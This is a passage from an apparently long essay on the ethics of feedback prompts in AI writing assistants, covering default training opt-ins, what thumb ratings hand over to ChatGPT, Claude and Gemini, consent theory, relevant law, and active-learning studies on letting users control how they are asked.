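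In Gray and colleagues' terms, the switch is preselection, a form of interface interference. It was not much of an obstruction, because it was on the same screen as the button. The cookie experiment suggests that the button's colour mattered little, but it didn't test a switch that was already on. It does show that many people dismiss a prompt without choosing, and that about half misunderstand what dismissing it does.

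An operator could measure the default's effect by setting the switch on for a random half of users and off for the other half. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second allowed training, the default would have determined the outcome for 40% of users. When a default has that much influence, users' settings are poor evidence of what they want, even if everyone could have changed them.

The five-year period also applies to feedback that people submit about Claude's answers, and Wheeler notes that the company may still process content reported through feedback tools after someone has opted out of training. Clicking a thumb button takes a second, but it can hand over material that the user had otherwise declined to share. Users can take this into account only if the button makes it clear.

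### When steering is acceptable

Defenders of persuasive design can answer much of this by pointing out that no interface is neutral. Gray and colleagues themselves write that "design is inherently a persuasive act". Someone has to decide which draft goes on the left and whether a setting starts on or off, and even setting every permission to "off" steers people.

A default that suits the operator sometimes also suits most users. After correcting for people's mistaken beliefs about closing banners, Farronato and colleagues estimate that about 63% of their participants intended to accept cookies. In their model, the best banner for consumers shows every option clearly but treats closing it as acceptance. This banner is worth about $0.60 more per user per week than typical American banners. The estimated gain from asking less often is larger. Letting people choose once for all websites, in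 their browser, would add another $3.70 per user per week, mainly by saving the roughly seven seconds they spend on each banner.

A question can also help the person who has to answer it, even if she finds it annoying. Before the assistant emails a client about a missed deadline, it might ask the user whether to apologise or just give the new date. The system learns from her answer because it can't predict it, and she benefits within a minute. If the assistant explains why it is asking and lets her skip the question, the question isn't manipulative, however much the system learns.

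Such a question differs from the four designs above in whether she knows its purpose, how easily she can refuse, and whose interest it serves.

| Design | Does the user know the purpose? | What does refusing cost? | Who mainly benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison that blocks work | Yes, if the prompt explains it | She can't continue | Operator, and the user if her drafts improve |
| Prompt that keeps returning | Usually | A few seconds each time, indefinitely | Usually the operator |
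| Disguised puzzle | No | Little, but she doesn't know what she would be refusing | Operator |
| Permission on by default | Only if she reads the prompt | One click, if she notices the switch | Operator, and future users |

Meeting one of these conditions doesn't make up for failing another. An honest explanation doesn't help someone who can't close the window, and an easy way to refuse doesn't help someone who doesn't know she is being asked. Good intentions are the weakest excuse, because operators usually judge their own. My Secret Pal, for example, was supposed to be good for children. Still, how much pressure is reasonable depends partly on the user's interest. Repeating a prompt once is easier to justify when she is about to email the wrong client than when the operator wants a rating.

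### What the law covers

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidance on making one option more prominent, making a service harder to leave than to join, and asking again after a user has decided, which is what the returning prompt does. But the article probably doesn't cover a private writing assistant, because it applies only to services that distribute their users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. It also excludes practices that EU data-protection or consumer law already covers.

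Data-protection law is more likely to apply, because a rating linked to someone's account is personal data. In its guidelines on deceptive design in social media, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, criticises repeated requests for more data and defaults that favour the most intrusive option. The guidelines cover social networks, but regulators could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot.

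The Decoder argues that Anthropic's switch breaks these rules because a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. It is right about the box, but European law also allows companies to use personal data on grounds other than consent. Wheeler notes that the new policy refers to a "legitimate interest", which requires a company to weigh its interests against the user's instead of obtaining her agreement. If that ground holds, the switch could be legal despite the pre-ticked box.

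In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Recent cases have mostly involved money. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had to pay $245 million over designs that led players to make accidental purchases. In 2023, as the University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive* recounts, the FTC sued Amazon for deceptively enrolling people in its Prime subscription and making it hard to cancel. Amazon settled in 2025 for $2.5 billion.

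California, Colorado and Connecticut restrict manipulative designs that companies use to collect more personal data. These laws could more easily cover a request for permission to train on someone's chats than a request to compare two drafts. Congress did not pass the DETOUR Act, a 2019 bill that would have gone further by barring large online services from using manipulative interfaces to obtain "consent or user data". User data includes answers to feedback prompts.

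The remaining test for prompts that take up only people's time is the FTC's unfairness test. The agency has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury, and ten seconds a week from 100 million users adds up. But Mathur and colleagues observe that the FTC has concentrated on significant injuries such as financial losses, so an operator that makes people compare two drafts before they can continue is unlikely to face action under this test.

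## What do autonomy and consent require of the one who asks?

An operator that wants an answer from someone needs her permission for the question, the format and what it will do with the answer. She may agree to any of these without agreeing to the others. To respect her autonomy, the operator must tell her honestly how it will use the answer and give her a real chance to refuse. Respect for her autonomy probably doesn't give her a right to the format she prefers, but it does give the operator several reasons to offer that format, and these reasons get stronger the less she gains from answering.

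### What a person consents to

When the writing assistant shows its user two drafts and asks which is better, her consent can be incomplete in different ways.

| Missing consent | What she has agreed to | What she hasn't agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| To being asked | Comparing drafts, and letting the operator learn from her choices | A question while she is answering an angry client |
| To the format | Being asked, and letting the operator learn from her answer | A prompt that accepts only a click when she wants to type a remark |
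| To the use | Picking a draft so that her own emails improve | Letting strangers read the email to train other products |

Asking for permission to ask questions is awkward because the request is itself a question. If it appears as a pop-up, it interrupts the user before she can say whether she minds pop-ups. *Pharmaceutical information systems and possible implementations of informed consent*, which deals with shared records of patients' medicines, lists four reasons that may weaken a duty to obtain consent, one of which is that the practice of obtaining it undermines people's autonomy. A permission request before every question would probably do that. It seems better for the operator to ask rarely at first and give the user an easy-to-find setting for making the questions more frequent or stopping them.

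In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp define informed consent as autonomous authorisation. A person gives it when she intentionally authorises something, substantially understands what she is authorising, and is not under someone else's control. They distinguish this from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on an unread form. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* similarly describes consent as a way to lift, within precise limits, people's normal protection from interference.

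Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. If the user hits the thumb button by accident while scrolling, she authorises nothing, even if she knows what the button does and nobody pressured her. If she clicks it on purpose but doesn't know that this also sends her whole conversation, she lacks understanding. If she knows what will happen but can't get her next draft until she answers, her choice isn't voluntary.

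In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that autonomy is the best reason to care about consent, because people use the word to mean many things, some of which matter little. She thinks consent matters because it assures people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), she adds that people consent to something as it is described to them, and their consent doesn't extend even to closely related descriptions. Someone who agrees to meet the new neighbour hasn't agreed to meet the tax inspector, even if they are the same person. In the same way, a user can agree to "rate this draft" without agreeing to "send us this email", although one click does both.

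The two accounts can lead to different judgments about formats. A prompt that honestly explains its purpose, accepts only a click and has a skip button neither deceives nor coerces anyone, so it passes O'Neill's test. Someone who values autonomy as self-direction may still think the user should have a say in how she answers. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts O'Neill's criticism of the usual view but considers her more modest purpose for consent inadequate.

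### What a click hands over

Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can let a company train on a conversation even after the user has opted out of training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* sets out this rule for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's 2025 terms and *Is my data used for model training?* have similar rules for Claude. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, covers more than the rated conversation.

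| Service | Normal treatment after the user has refused training | After she clicks a thumb |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI doesn't train on new conversations | OpenAI may train on the entire conversation |
| Claude | Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days and doesn't train on them | Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Gemini | Google keeps chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them | Google collects the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploads and data from connected apps, and may use them to develop its machine learning; it keeps reviewed material for up to three years |

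A click can thus make storage last about 60 times as long at Anthropic and 365 times as long at Google. Separate rules cover conversations that the companies examine for safety. In Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out Google's models, voting between two responses also lets the company record the conversation, any uploaded files and both responses, according to Google's *Feedback*.

The companies can reasonably argue that a thumbs-down is of little use without the answer it refers to. Google describes the last 24 hours of chats as context that can help it understand the feedback. But a developer can usually understand a complaint about one email from that email and the request that produced it, without seeing everything else the user discussed that day.

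The permission is voluntary, since Anthropic's terms, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Feedback License Grant*, rule out any obligation to give feedback. It is less certain that users understand what they are permitting. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic also explained the possible use for training in a dialog box when people gave feedback. That is a good time to explain it, because the user can still see the conversation while deciding whether to share it. A privacy policy she accepted months earlier does much less to inform this choice.

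Manson and O'Neill (2007), though, argue in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. A form with twenty boxes would take longer to fill in than the rating and might leave the user less sure of what she had agreed to. Two buttons, "Send this answer" and "Send the whole conversation", would let her make the choice that matters most.

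Revoking the permission is harder than giving it. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from her account. This protects her privacy but presumably makes her conversation hard to find if she changes her mind. At Google, deleting her Gemini activity doesn't delete the chats that human reviewers have seen. If a company deletes a conversation after training on it, it still can't easily remove what the model learned.

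Asking for feedback may also require permission from people other than the one who clicks. Emails often contain other people's secrets. Google tells AI Studio users not to submit feedback on conversations with sensitive, confidential or personal information, but few conversations with a writing assistant are free of it. Anthropic doesn't train on data from its commercial products by default, but *Is my data used for training?* says it may do so when someone sends feedback with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. An employee's click could therefore release a conversation that her employer wanted to keep out of training. OpenAI gives organisations more control in its Playground, a tool for testing models, where they can choose whether members see a thumbs-down button.

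### Four arguments for the preferred format

Autonomy includes choosing how to express oneself. A user who types a remark decides what it is about, but a user who compares two drafts can only answer the system's question. If the drafts differ only in length, she may not care about that difference, and she has no way to mention that both sound like her old boss.

A listener may need some structure to understand her, however. "Too stiff" could refer to the greeting, the vocabulary or the length of the sentences, and if the system guesses wrong, her freedom to choose her words has gained her little. People accept such limits from one another, as when an interpreter asks a speaker to use short sentences. But this argument for structure only holds when the system can't understand the remark, and it has become weaker because language models can now interpret a typed complaint far better than older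 software could. It justifies a follow-up question about what "stiff" means more easily than a prompt that won't accept the remark.

Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. A system that chooses a question format only by how much information it is expected to yield comes close to doing so, since it treats the user as a source of answers, regardless of how she feels about giving them.

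But Kant didn't forbid people to use one another. Someone who posts a letter uses the postal workers, who have agreed to the job and get paid for it. Likewise, a user may share the aim of improving the assistant, and if she doesn't, she may refuse. This reply seems right as long as she knows the aim and can refuse without losing the service. The argument is therefore mostly about being asked at all and how the answer is used, rather than about the format, since a user who gladly answers a question in a format she finds slightly tedious is hardly being treated as a mere means.

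People care about how others reach decisions as well as the results. In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) call the well-being people get from the process itself procedural utility. They attribute it to three psychological needs: autonomy, relatedness (feeling connected and respected) and competence. The format of a question could serve or frustrate each of these needs. The user might feel more in control when she types, more respected when the assistant responds to her words, and less competent when she can't tell two drafts apart.

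A 1993 study by Allan Lind and colleagues looked at people in court-ordered arbitration, who could accept the award or go to trial. Better awards made people more likely to accept, but whether they thought the procedure was fair mattered much more. These were real disputes, which makes the finding more relevant outside the laboratory. The researchers couldn't randomly assign feelings of fairness, though, so some other difference between the litigants may explain part of the result.

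In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this on about 180 undergraduates. The experimenter set each student a performance goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, others could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change the goal, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, and those who spoke too late to change the goal still rated it fairer than those who never spoke, so influence and being heard both mattered.

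That last result suggests that a text box has value for users beyond what the system learns from it. It also means that an operator could make people feel better with a text box whose contents nobody reads, which would be a deception. The experiment did not compare formats. A pairwise comparison also gives the user a say, and possibly more influence than a remark if the system learns more from it. The research is therefore better evidence for asking people than for asking them in the format they prefer. Frey and colleagues do give designers one reason for caution. They expect that a good outcome may bring little satisfaction if people dislike the procedure behind it, so better drafts may not make up for a month of tedious comparisons.

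The political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of democratic discussion, from internal exclusion, which lets them in but gives their way of speaking no weight. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason That Speaks to People*, considers the idea of internal exclusion a very important contribution to democratic theory. As Scudder (2015) summarises them, Young and the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that a rule admitting only rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, over those who use emotional speech or rhetoric.

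Feedback prompts can exclude people in the same way. A nurse might explain what is wrong with a draft letter by describing a patient who misread a similar one. Her story contains a warning about letters of that kind, but a thumbs-down records only that she disliked this draft.

Free text, however, gives more influence to people who write easily and have time, and less to those who write slowly or in a second language, who may prefer to click. Young wanted greetings, rhetoric and stories to count alongside argument, so her view supports offering several formats more than it supports any single one. Her view also requires somebody to act on the stories. If the nurse can type as much as she likes but the system learns only from her thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, she remains internally excluded.

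### The case for the informative format

The user has an interest in being understood, which may conflict with the format she prefers. If she types "nicer, please" every week and the assistant keeps misunderstanding her, letting her continue is not kind.

Asking more informative questions can also mean asking fewer of them, but that doesn't always save time. In the earlier example, a thumbs rating carries 0.3 bits and takes 3 seconds, while a comparison carries 0.53 bits and takes 15 seconds. To collect six bits, ignoring any overlap between answers, the assistant needs 20 thumbs ratings or 12 comparisons. The comparisons interrupt the user eight fewer times but take her three minutes instead of one. Which is less of a burden depends on whether she minds the interruptions or the reading more, and she knows that better than the operator does.

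The choice of format can also affect third parties. If a clinic uses the assistant to write to patients and the system learns the wrong thing from the staff's vague remarks, patients may get instructions they can't follow. Their safety surely matters more than a receptionist's dislike of comparisons, but the clinic still has to show that comparisons would prevent the errors. Paying a few staff members to test the letters carefully might prevent more errors than interrupting everyone.

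Doctors face the same choice of format. A patient with chest pain may want to begin with her stressful week, while the doctor wants to know where it hurts, whether the pain spreads to her arm and whether it gets worse on the stairs. The doctor asks these questions because the answers separate a heart problem from a pulled muscle. Few patients would feel that these questions violated their autonomy.

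However, the doctor's questions are acceptable in large part because the patient came for a diagnosis, the doctor has a duty to act in her interest, and the answers help her within minutes. She can also refuse a question or add something the doctor didn't ask about. Little of this depends on how informative the questions are. A writing assistant that asks about the tone of an important email may meet all these conditions. One that asks for comparisons to train next year's model may meet only the condition that the user can refuse, and it fails that one too if the operator removes the skip button.

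Doctors can also impose structure too early. In 1984, Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel reported on recordings of 74 visits. Only 23% of patients got to finish their opening statement, and the doctors who interrupted did so after 18 seconds on average. A patient doesn't necessarily mention her most serious complaint first, so a doctor who immediately pursues the first one may be investigating the wrong problem. Letting the patient speak freely before asking structured questions serves both her autonomy and the diagnosis. The assistant could likewise read the user's remark before deciding what to compare.

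### Who benefits from the answer

The weight these arguments deserve depends on who gains. Suppose the assistant asks the user for 30 comparisons a month. At 15 seconds each, they take the user 7.5 minutes.

In one version, only she benefits, because the better drafts save her 20 minutes of editing. The case for the informative format is strongest here, and she has little reason to complain that the operator is using her as a mere means. But the time she spends is her own, and she may reasonably decide that a net gain of 12.5 minutes isn't worth the tedium, just as people decline to learn keyboard shortcuts that would save them time. The operator can tell her about the 20 minutes and recommend the comparisons, but forcing them on her for her own good would be paternalistic.

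In another version, the assistant already knows her taste, and her answers help new users. If her 7.5 minutes of answering save 1,000 people one minute each, they save over 16 hours in total. She also got better drafts in her first week because earlier users answered, so it seems fair to ask her for something in return. But she never agreed to repay them, and an operator that earns money from the exchange is in a weak position to insist that she does. It may ask, explain who benefits and spread the questions evenly. The argument from exclusion is stronger here than in the first version, where a bad format harms only the user whose drafts depend on her answers. Here, users who can't cope with the format also lose their influence on a product that everybody shares.

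In the last version, only the operator benefits, say because it uses the comparisons to build an unrelated advertising product. Her answers neither help the assistant understand her nor protect anyone, so there is no longer a case for the informative format. She also shares no aim with the operator, though it could give her one by paying her. At $20 an hour, 7.5 minutes are worth $2.50, which the operator could offer as a monthly discount that she is free to decline. Paid annotators compare answers all day on such terms, and no one's autonomy suffers merely because the employer chose the format. But payment doesn't settle how the operator may use the answers, since someone may be willing to sell 7.5 minutes of her attention but not the emails she looked at.

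### Experiments on users

An operator can also learn without asking people, by varying what it shows them. Bird and colleagues consider this more troubling when the system chooses and runs the tests itself, especially in services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. In a talk on the same work, they apply three principles from research on human subjects: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimising their risk) and justice (distributing the risk fairly).

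Justice is a particular problem for systems that test where their predictions are uncertain. If most of the assistant's users like short emails, it can soon predict what to send them. A user with unusual taste is harder to predict, so she gets more of the test drafts and more of the bad ones.

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) studies a related worry mathematically. It measures a group's regret, the total benefit its members lose because the system doesn't always give them the best option. In an example inspired by driving directions, a standard learning algorithm did worse for a minority when it served everybody than when it served the minority alone. The minority's regret grew with the square root of the number of users in the first case and stayed below a fixed limit in the second. In a slightly different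 example, the minority did better when the algorithm served everybody. The paper proves that no algorithm can always match the better of the two results, so a designer can't remove the problem just by choosing a better algorithm.

They also found that a greedy algorithm, which always shows the option that currently looks best, can do nearly as well as any algorithm could, with almost no harm to the minority. It never sacrifices one user's experience to learn something for the next. But the available options must vary enough by chance from one user to the next, or the algorithm can get stuck on a poor one. The writing assistant may therefore learn enough from ordinary variation between emails, without deliberate tests. It can't learn this way about a quality that never varies, such as its tone if it always writes formally.

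People disagree about whether operators need consent for such tests. jefftk (2019) points out in *Experiments and Consent* that academia and medicine rely on informed consent but most other fields don't, and that organisations constantly experiment to learn the effects of their actions. A bakery can try a new recipe without asking its customers for consent. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that social media and generative AI now experiment on people constantly, with no institution to prevent harm. A user may never learn that her draft was a test, whereas the bakery's customers can taste the change.

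Even research ethics allows exceptions to consent. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), which discusses online experiments with bots, notes that American research rules allow consent to be waived if the risk is extremely low and consent is hard to obtain. It also cites a survey in which only 22% of researchers thought consent was always necessary. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system that learned how to respond to abuse on a social network by acting on users without their individual consent. Its developers couldn't predict which users it would act on. They also feared that people who knew about the study would behave differently and that volunteers would not be typical. The project's reviewers decided the network's terms of service were transparent enough.

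Those reasons are fairly good when the system is trying to catch abusers, who are unlikely to volunteer. They don't apply to the writing assistant. An informal test draft carries little risk if the user reads it before sending, so it may meet one condition for a waiver. But the assistant fails the other condition, because one sentence during sign-up would be enough to get consent.

### Watching instead of asking

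Silent observation takes none of the user's time, so it can seem more respectful than asking. A good waiter notices that a regular customer leaves her olives and stops bringing them, and she would find it odd if he asked about olives on every visit. On the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, this differs from spying because the information flows in a way that fits the setting. Customers expect waiters to look at their plates, but not to film their faces or tell the supermarket about the olives.

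An unwelcome question has one moral advantage over hidden observation because the user can see it. She learns that the operator wants something and can refuse, answer carefully or complain, but she can't refuse or correct observation she doesn't know about. If she spends a long time on a draft because the phone rang, the system may conclude that the draft was hard to read, whereas in a conversation she could explain. A system that gives more weight to her behaviour than to her words also takes away some of her authority to say what she wants. It may sometimes predict her better that way, as the study of email assistance by Lai and colleagues suggests, but she should be able to overrule it.

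Google collects records of how people interact with Gemini, along with information about their devices and apps. In Europe and Britain, it relies mainly on its legitimate interests as its legal basis for using such data to improve its services, but it relies on consent, which users can withdraw, to use audio and recordings of live sessions to improve services for everyone. This distinction roughly follows what most people would find intrusive, but users have to object to the less intrusive kind of observation if they don't want it.

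Observing the writing assistant's user therefore respects her more than asking her an unwelcome question, provided she knows about the observation, can switch it off, and would expect it from a program that edits text. Learning from her corrections would probably meet these conditions, but tracking her gaze through a webcam would not, unless she had specifically agreed to it, as the participants in the study by Chang and colleagues had. If the operator would observe her secretly, asking her to make the tedious comparison treats her better, because she then knows that she is teaching the system.

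## How much learning is lost when people control how they are asked?

A system seems to learn almost as much when people control its questions, as long as it can still ask some. In the most direct experiment, people taught a robot almost as well when it asked questions only at their invitation as when it asked after every example. But the experiments are small, and on one film site, sharing control between the users and the system worked worse than giving either full control. Language models have also made it practical for the system to choose the topic and let people answer in their own words.

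### A robot that waits for an invitation

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach a humanoid robot, Simon, four concepts (house, snowman, alien and ice cream). People built each example from two paper cut-outs that varied in colour, shape and size. A house, for instance, was any pink triangle above any square. They then either told Simon whether the example was a house or tested Simon by asking. People stopped when they thought Simon had learned the concept or was no longer making progress.

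Simon kept track of all the rules that fitted the examples so far. When it asked a question, it looked for an arrangement on which those rules were evenly split, so that either answer would eliminate half of them. It then asked the person to swap one shape, for example by replacing the bottom piece with a large pink circle. Sometimes reaching that arrangement took two swaps, and Simon learned nothing from the first.

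Each person taught the robot Simon in four modes. In one it never asked anything, and in another it asked after every example. In the conditional mode, it asked only after an example that had taught it nothing, or when few of the possible arrangements could still teach it anything. In the invited mode, it asked only when the person said, "Simon, do you have any questions?" The experimenter told people they didn't have to do what Simon requested. *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (Cakmak, 2012) gives the detailed results.

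| | No questions | Every turn | Conditional | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the end | 77.8% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| People who taught the exact rule | 6 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Minutes spent teaching | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Questions asked | 0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Share of questions answered | – | 79% | 69% | 66% |
| Who was in control (7 = the robot) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
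| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

How much Simon learned did not differ significantly between the three modes in which it asked questions. In the invited mode, it asked half as many questions as in the every-turn mode, and its final accuracy score (F1) was only 2.5 points lower. F1 combines the share of things Simon would call houses that really are houses with the share of all houses it would recognise.

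These results don't rule out a real loss. Four of the 24 people failed to teach the exact rule in the invited mode, and with so few people, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%. Some participants mentioned forgetting to invite questions, so their robot behaved much like the silent one.

When people had to choose between the conditional and the invited mode, two thirds preferred to invite the questions. The others thought the conditional mode took less effort and felt more balanced. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The survey identified the two sessions by concept, alien or ice cream, so some people may have been thinking of the concept rather than the mode. Nobody had to choose between the invited mode and the every-turn mode, which people rated the easiest of all. One person liked the every-turn mode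 because "I didn't have to think", while another said it "made me feel unnecessary".

The comparison with the silent robot is less reliable because the silent mode always came first. People had already practised teaching Simon by the time it started asking questions, so practice may explain part of the rise from 77.8% accuracy. Each mode also always used the same concept. And the experimenters gave people an exact definition of a house made of paper shapes in advance, whereas nobody can give the user of the writing assistant a definition of her taste.

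### Why people refused some questions

People answered a smaller share of the questions when the robot asked less often, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues had expected. Judging by their figures, though, people don't seem to have been objecting to the less demanding robot.

| | Every turn | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that could teach Simon something | 93% | 74% |
| Of those, share answered | 84% | 87% |
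| Of the useless questions, share answered | 9% | 17% |

People answered useful questions at about the same rate in both modes. The conditional robot asked more useless ones, because it often waited until there was little left to learn and then needed an extra swap to reach a useful arrangement. People noticed this, and some tested Simon on the arrangement it had requested and found that it could already answer correctly. Cakmak and colleagues also suggest that people who had led the teaching from the start may have been reluctant to let the robot interrupt their plan.

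A refusal can thus be a judgement about the question. If the user of the writing assistant skips a comparison, she may be tired of comparisons, or she may have seen that the two drafts differ only in a comma. In the second case, a system that switches her to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings after every few refusals would be changing the format when the problem was the pair of drafts.

Questions also helped people judge how much Simon had learned. People expected it to recognise 88% of future examples correctly when it asked no questions, ten points above its actual score. When it did ask questions, they underestimated its score by four to six points and often kept teaching after it had finished learning. A user who switches off every question might therefore overestimate how much the assistant has learned about her, and blame herself or the product when the drafts don't improve.

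### When a person can teach better than a system can ask

In theory, a person who controls the teaching can do at least as well as any system that chooses its own questions. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, cite a proof that an active learner can never learn faster than a passive learner with an ideal teacher. The reason is that the teacher already knows the answer. For rules like Simon's, an ideal teacher needs

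min(*r* + 2, *n* + 1)

examples, where *n* is the number of features and *r* is how many of them matter. A house has six features (the colour, shape and size of each piece), and three of them matter, so five examples are enough. The teacher starts with two houses that differ in everything irrelevant, such as a large pink triangle on a small green square and a small pink triangle on a large yellow square. Together they eliminate three features at once. Then she shows three near misses, such as a green triangle on a square, each of which proves that one of the remaining features matters.

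Simon could not do as well by asking questions. After one example of a house, each of the six features might or might not matter, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. Halving these until one remains takes six questions, or seven examples counting the first house.

But most people are not ideal teachers. Only a quarter of Simon's teachers conveyed the exact rule without the help of questions. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore propose *mixed initiative*, in which the person and the system both choose examples. They also suggest showing people how to teach. The writing assistant could tell its user, "Show me two emails you like that have as little in common as possible."

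She wouldn't need examples to express some preferences. Suppose the longest email she finds acceptable is between 0 and 320 words long. If the assistant asks whether particular lengths are too long, it needs five questions to find her limit to within ten words. If she knows her limit, she could instead type "never more than 150 words".

### Choosing which films to rate

Recommender systems have a similar problem with new users, since they can't recommend anything sensible until they know something about a person's taste. In *Getting to Know You*, Rashid, Albert and colleagues compared six ways for a system to learn about a new user. In 2003, members of the same research group at the University of Minnesota tested what happens when new users of the film site MovieLens help choose which films they rate. New users had to rate 10 to 15 films before they got recommendations. In one version of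 the sign-up, the system listed films for them to rate. In another they named the films themselves, and a third combined the two.

| Who chose the films | Accuracy of the resulting model | Time to sign up | Later loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Good | Shorter | Lower |
| The user | Good | Longer | Higher |
| Both | Worse | – | No higher than with the system's list |

Naming films took people longer, yet these users were more loyal to the site afterwards, and the system learned their taste about as accurately. In this case, giving up control over the questions cost the system nothing in accuracy. It may even have gained. If a loyal user rates one film a week for 25 weeks instead of 20, at 0.8 bits per rating, she provides four more bits. (The numbers are invented.)

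Surprisingly for a compromise, the mixed version produced less accurate models than either pure version, and it brought no gain in loyalty. Perhaps people named a few favourites and then paid less attention to the system's list, so the system got neither a full set of films they cared about nor a full set it had chosen as informative. This is only a guess, and a different mixture might have worked better. Simon's conditional and invited modes were also mixtures, and they worked well.

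The loyalty result needs some caution too, because a longer sign-up can drive away people who weren't very interested, and those who get through it will then look more loyal. But other research on film recommendations also links control to satisfaction. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023), a field experiment with two new interfaces for exploring films, reports that people's satisfaction depended on how much control they had and how much they liked the interface.

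### Putting questions in a comfortable order

A system can choose its own questions and still make them easier to answer by changing their order. An active learning system that always picks the question with the most uncertain answer may jump from the greeting in a letter of condolence to the length of an invoice reminder. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that such jumps slow people down and lead to mistakes. They designed a strategy that keeps the user's workload low by considering the flow of the questions, and compared it with standard active learning and a hybrid of the two. They tested the strategies with 26 people who taught a small humanoid robot called NAO, and concluded that the hybrid was a good compromise between learning and workload.

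The compromise can be smaller than it looks, because mistakes also reduce how much the assistant learns from an answer. Suppose the question that looks most informative has two equally likely answers, but it is unrelated to the previous question and the user answers wrongly 20% of the time. Her answer provides 0.28 bits of information. A follow-up to the previous question is more predictable, with one answer 75% likely, but she answers it wrongly only 10% of the time. Her answer to the follow-up provides 0.41 bits, nearly 50% more. *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), a dissertation that includes the NAO experiment, reaches a similar conclusion that efficient questions may not be the best ones when teachers can make mistakes.

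People don't necessarily dislike a learner that leads. *Active Learning Improves the Teacher's Experience* (Reynaud, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos, 2022) reports a case in which teachers had a better experience when the system chose the examples. Simon's teachers also enjoyed every mode in which it asked questions more than the one in which it stayed silent.

### Letting people decide how much to say

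Another way to share control is to let people choose the level of detail. In 2010, Joost Broekens and colleagues studied when people are willing to put more effort into feedback so they can say more. How much detail people wanted to give depended on how well they knew an item and what they thought of it. To add detail, they preferred expressing their feelings to using a rating scale with finer steps. A system that requires the same detail about every item therefore asks for too much about some and too little about others. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, from the same line of research, adds that an interface should actively help people work out what they want.

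The writing assistant could show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every draft and open a text box only if the user wants to add something. She would probably comment mostly on drafts she felt strongly about, which helps in interpreting the lack of comments on the others.

A better-designed set of questions can also collect more information from people without tiring them. For *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020) first asked 23 people at a software company to pick their favourite articles and images and explain why. They used the explanations to build TellY, a short questionnaire with four prompts, such as "Goals I have currently" and "Qualities I like", each with up to ten options to tick. They then randomly assigned 518 online workers to TellY or one of three common formats. Afterwards, all the workers bookmarked articles and images, and the researchers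 used a model to predict the bookmarks from the workers' answers.

| Format | Median time | Effort (1 to 7) | "This should reveal what I like" (1 to 7) | Prediction score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality quiz | 29 seconds | 2.30 | 3.29 | 0.26 |
| Ticking topics, such as sport | 16 seconds | 2.27 | 4.64 | 0.30 |
| Rating 12 sample items | 55 seconds | 2.53 | 4.51 | 0.30 |
| TellY | 38 seconds | 2.26 | 3.92 | 0.34 |

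TellY led to the best predictions, and people found it no harder than the other formats. It took more than twice as long as ticking topics, though, so someone in a hurry could reasonably tick topics and accept slightly worse recommendations. Rating sample items took the longest and led to no better predictions than ticking topics.

TellY had an advantage in this test because Schnabel and colleagues had written its options from what people said about the same articles and similar images. It may do less well with other material. The study also didn't let anyone choose a format. If it had, many people trying to help the system might have chosen the wrong one. Participants thought that topics and sample items revealed the most about them, perhaps because these formats are familiar, and rated TellY clearly lower. Designers who offer a choice should therefore say what each format is good for.

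### Answering in one's own words

Free text gives people more control than any other format, but until recently it was also the hardest for systems to use. Schnabel and colleagues still described learning from people's own words as an open problem in 2020. Language models can now extract structure from ordinary remarks, so people can choose their own words while the system can still choose what to ask about. If a user types "too stiff", the assistant can work out several things she might mean and ask her about the most likely ones. It can then store the result as a rule, such as "use first names with regular clients", and apply it to the next draft.

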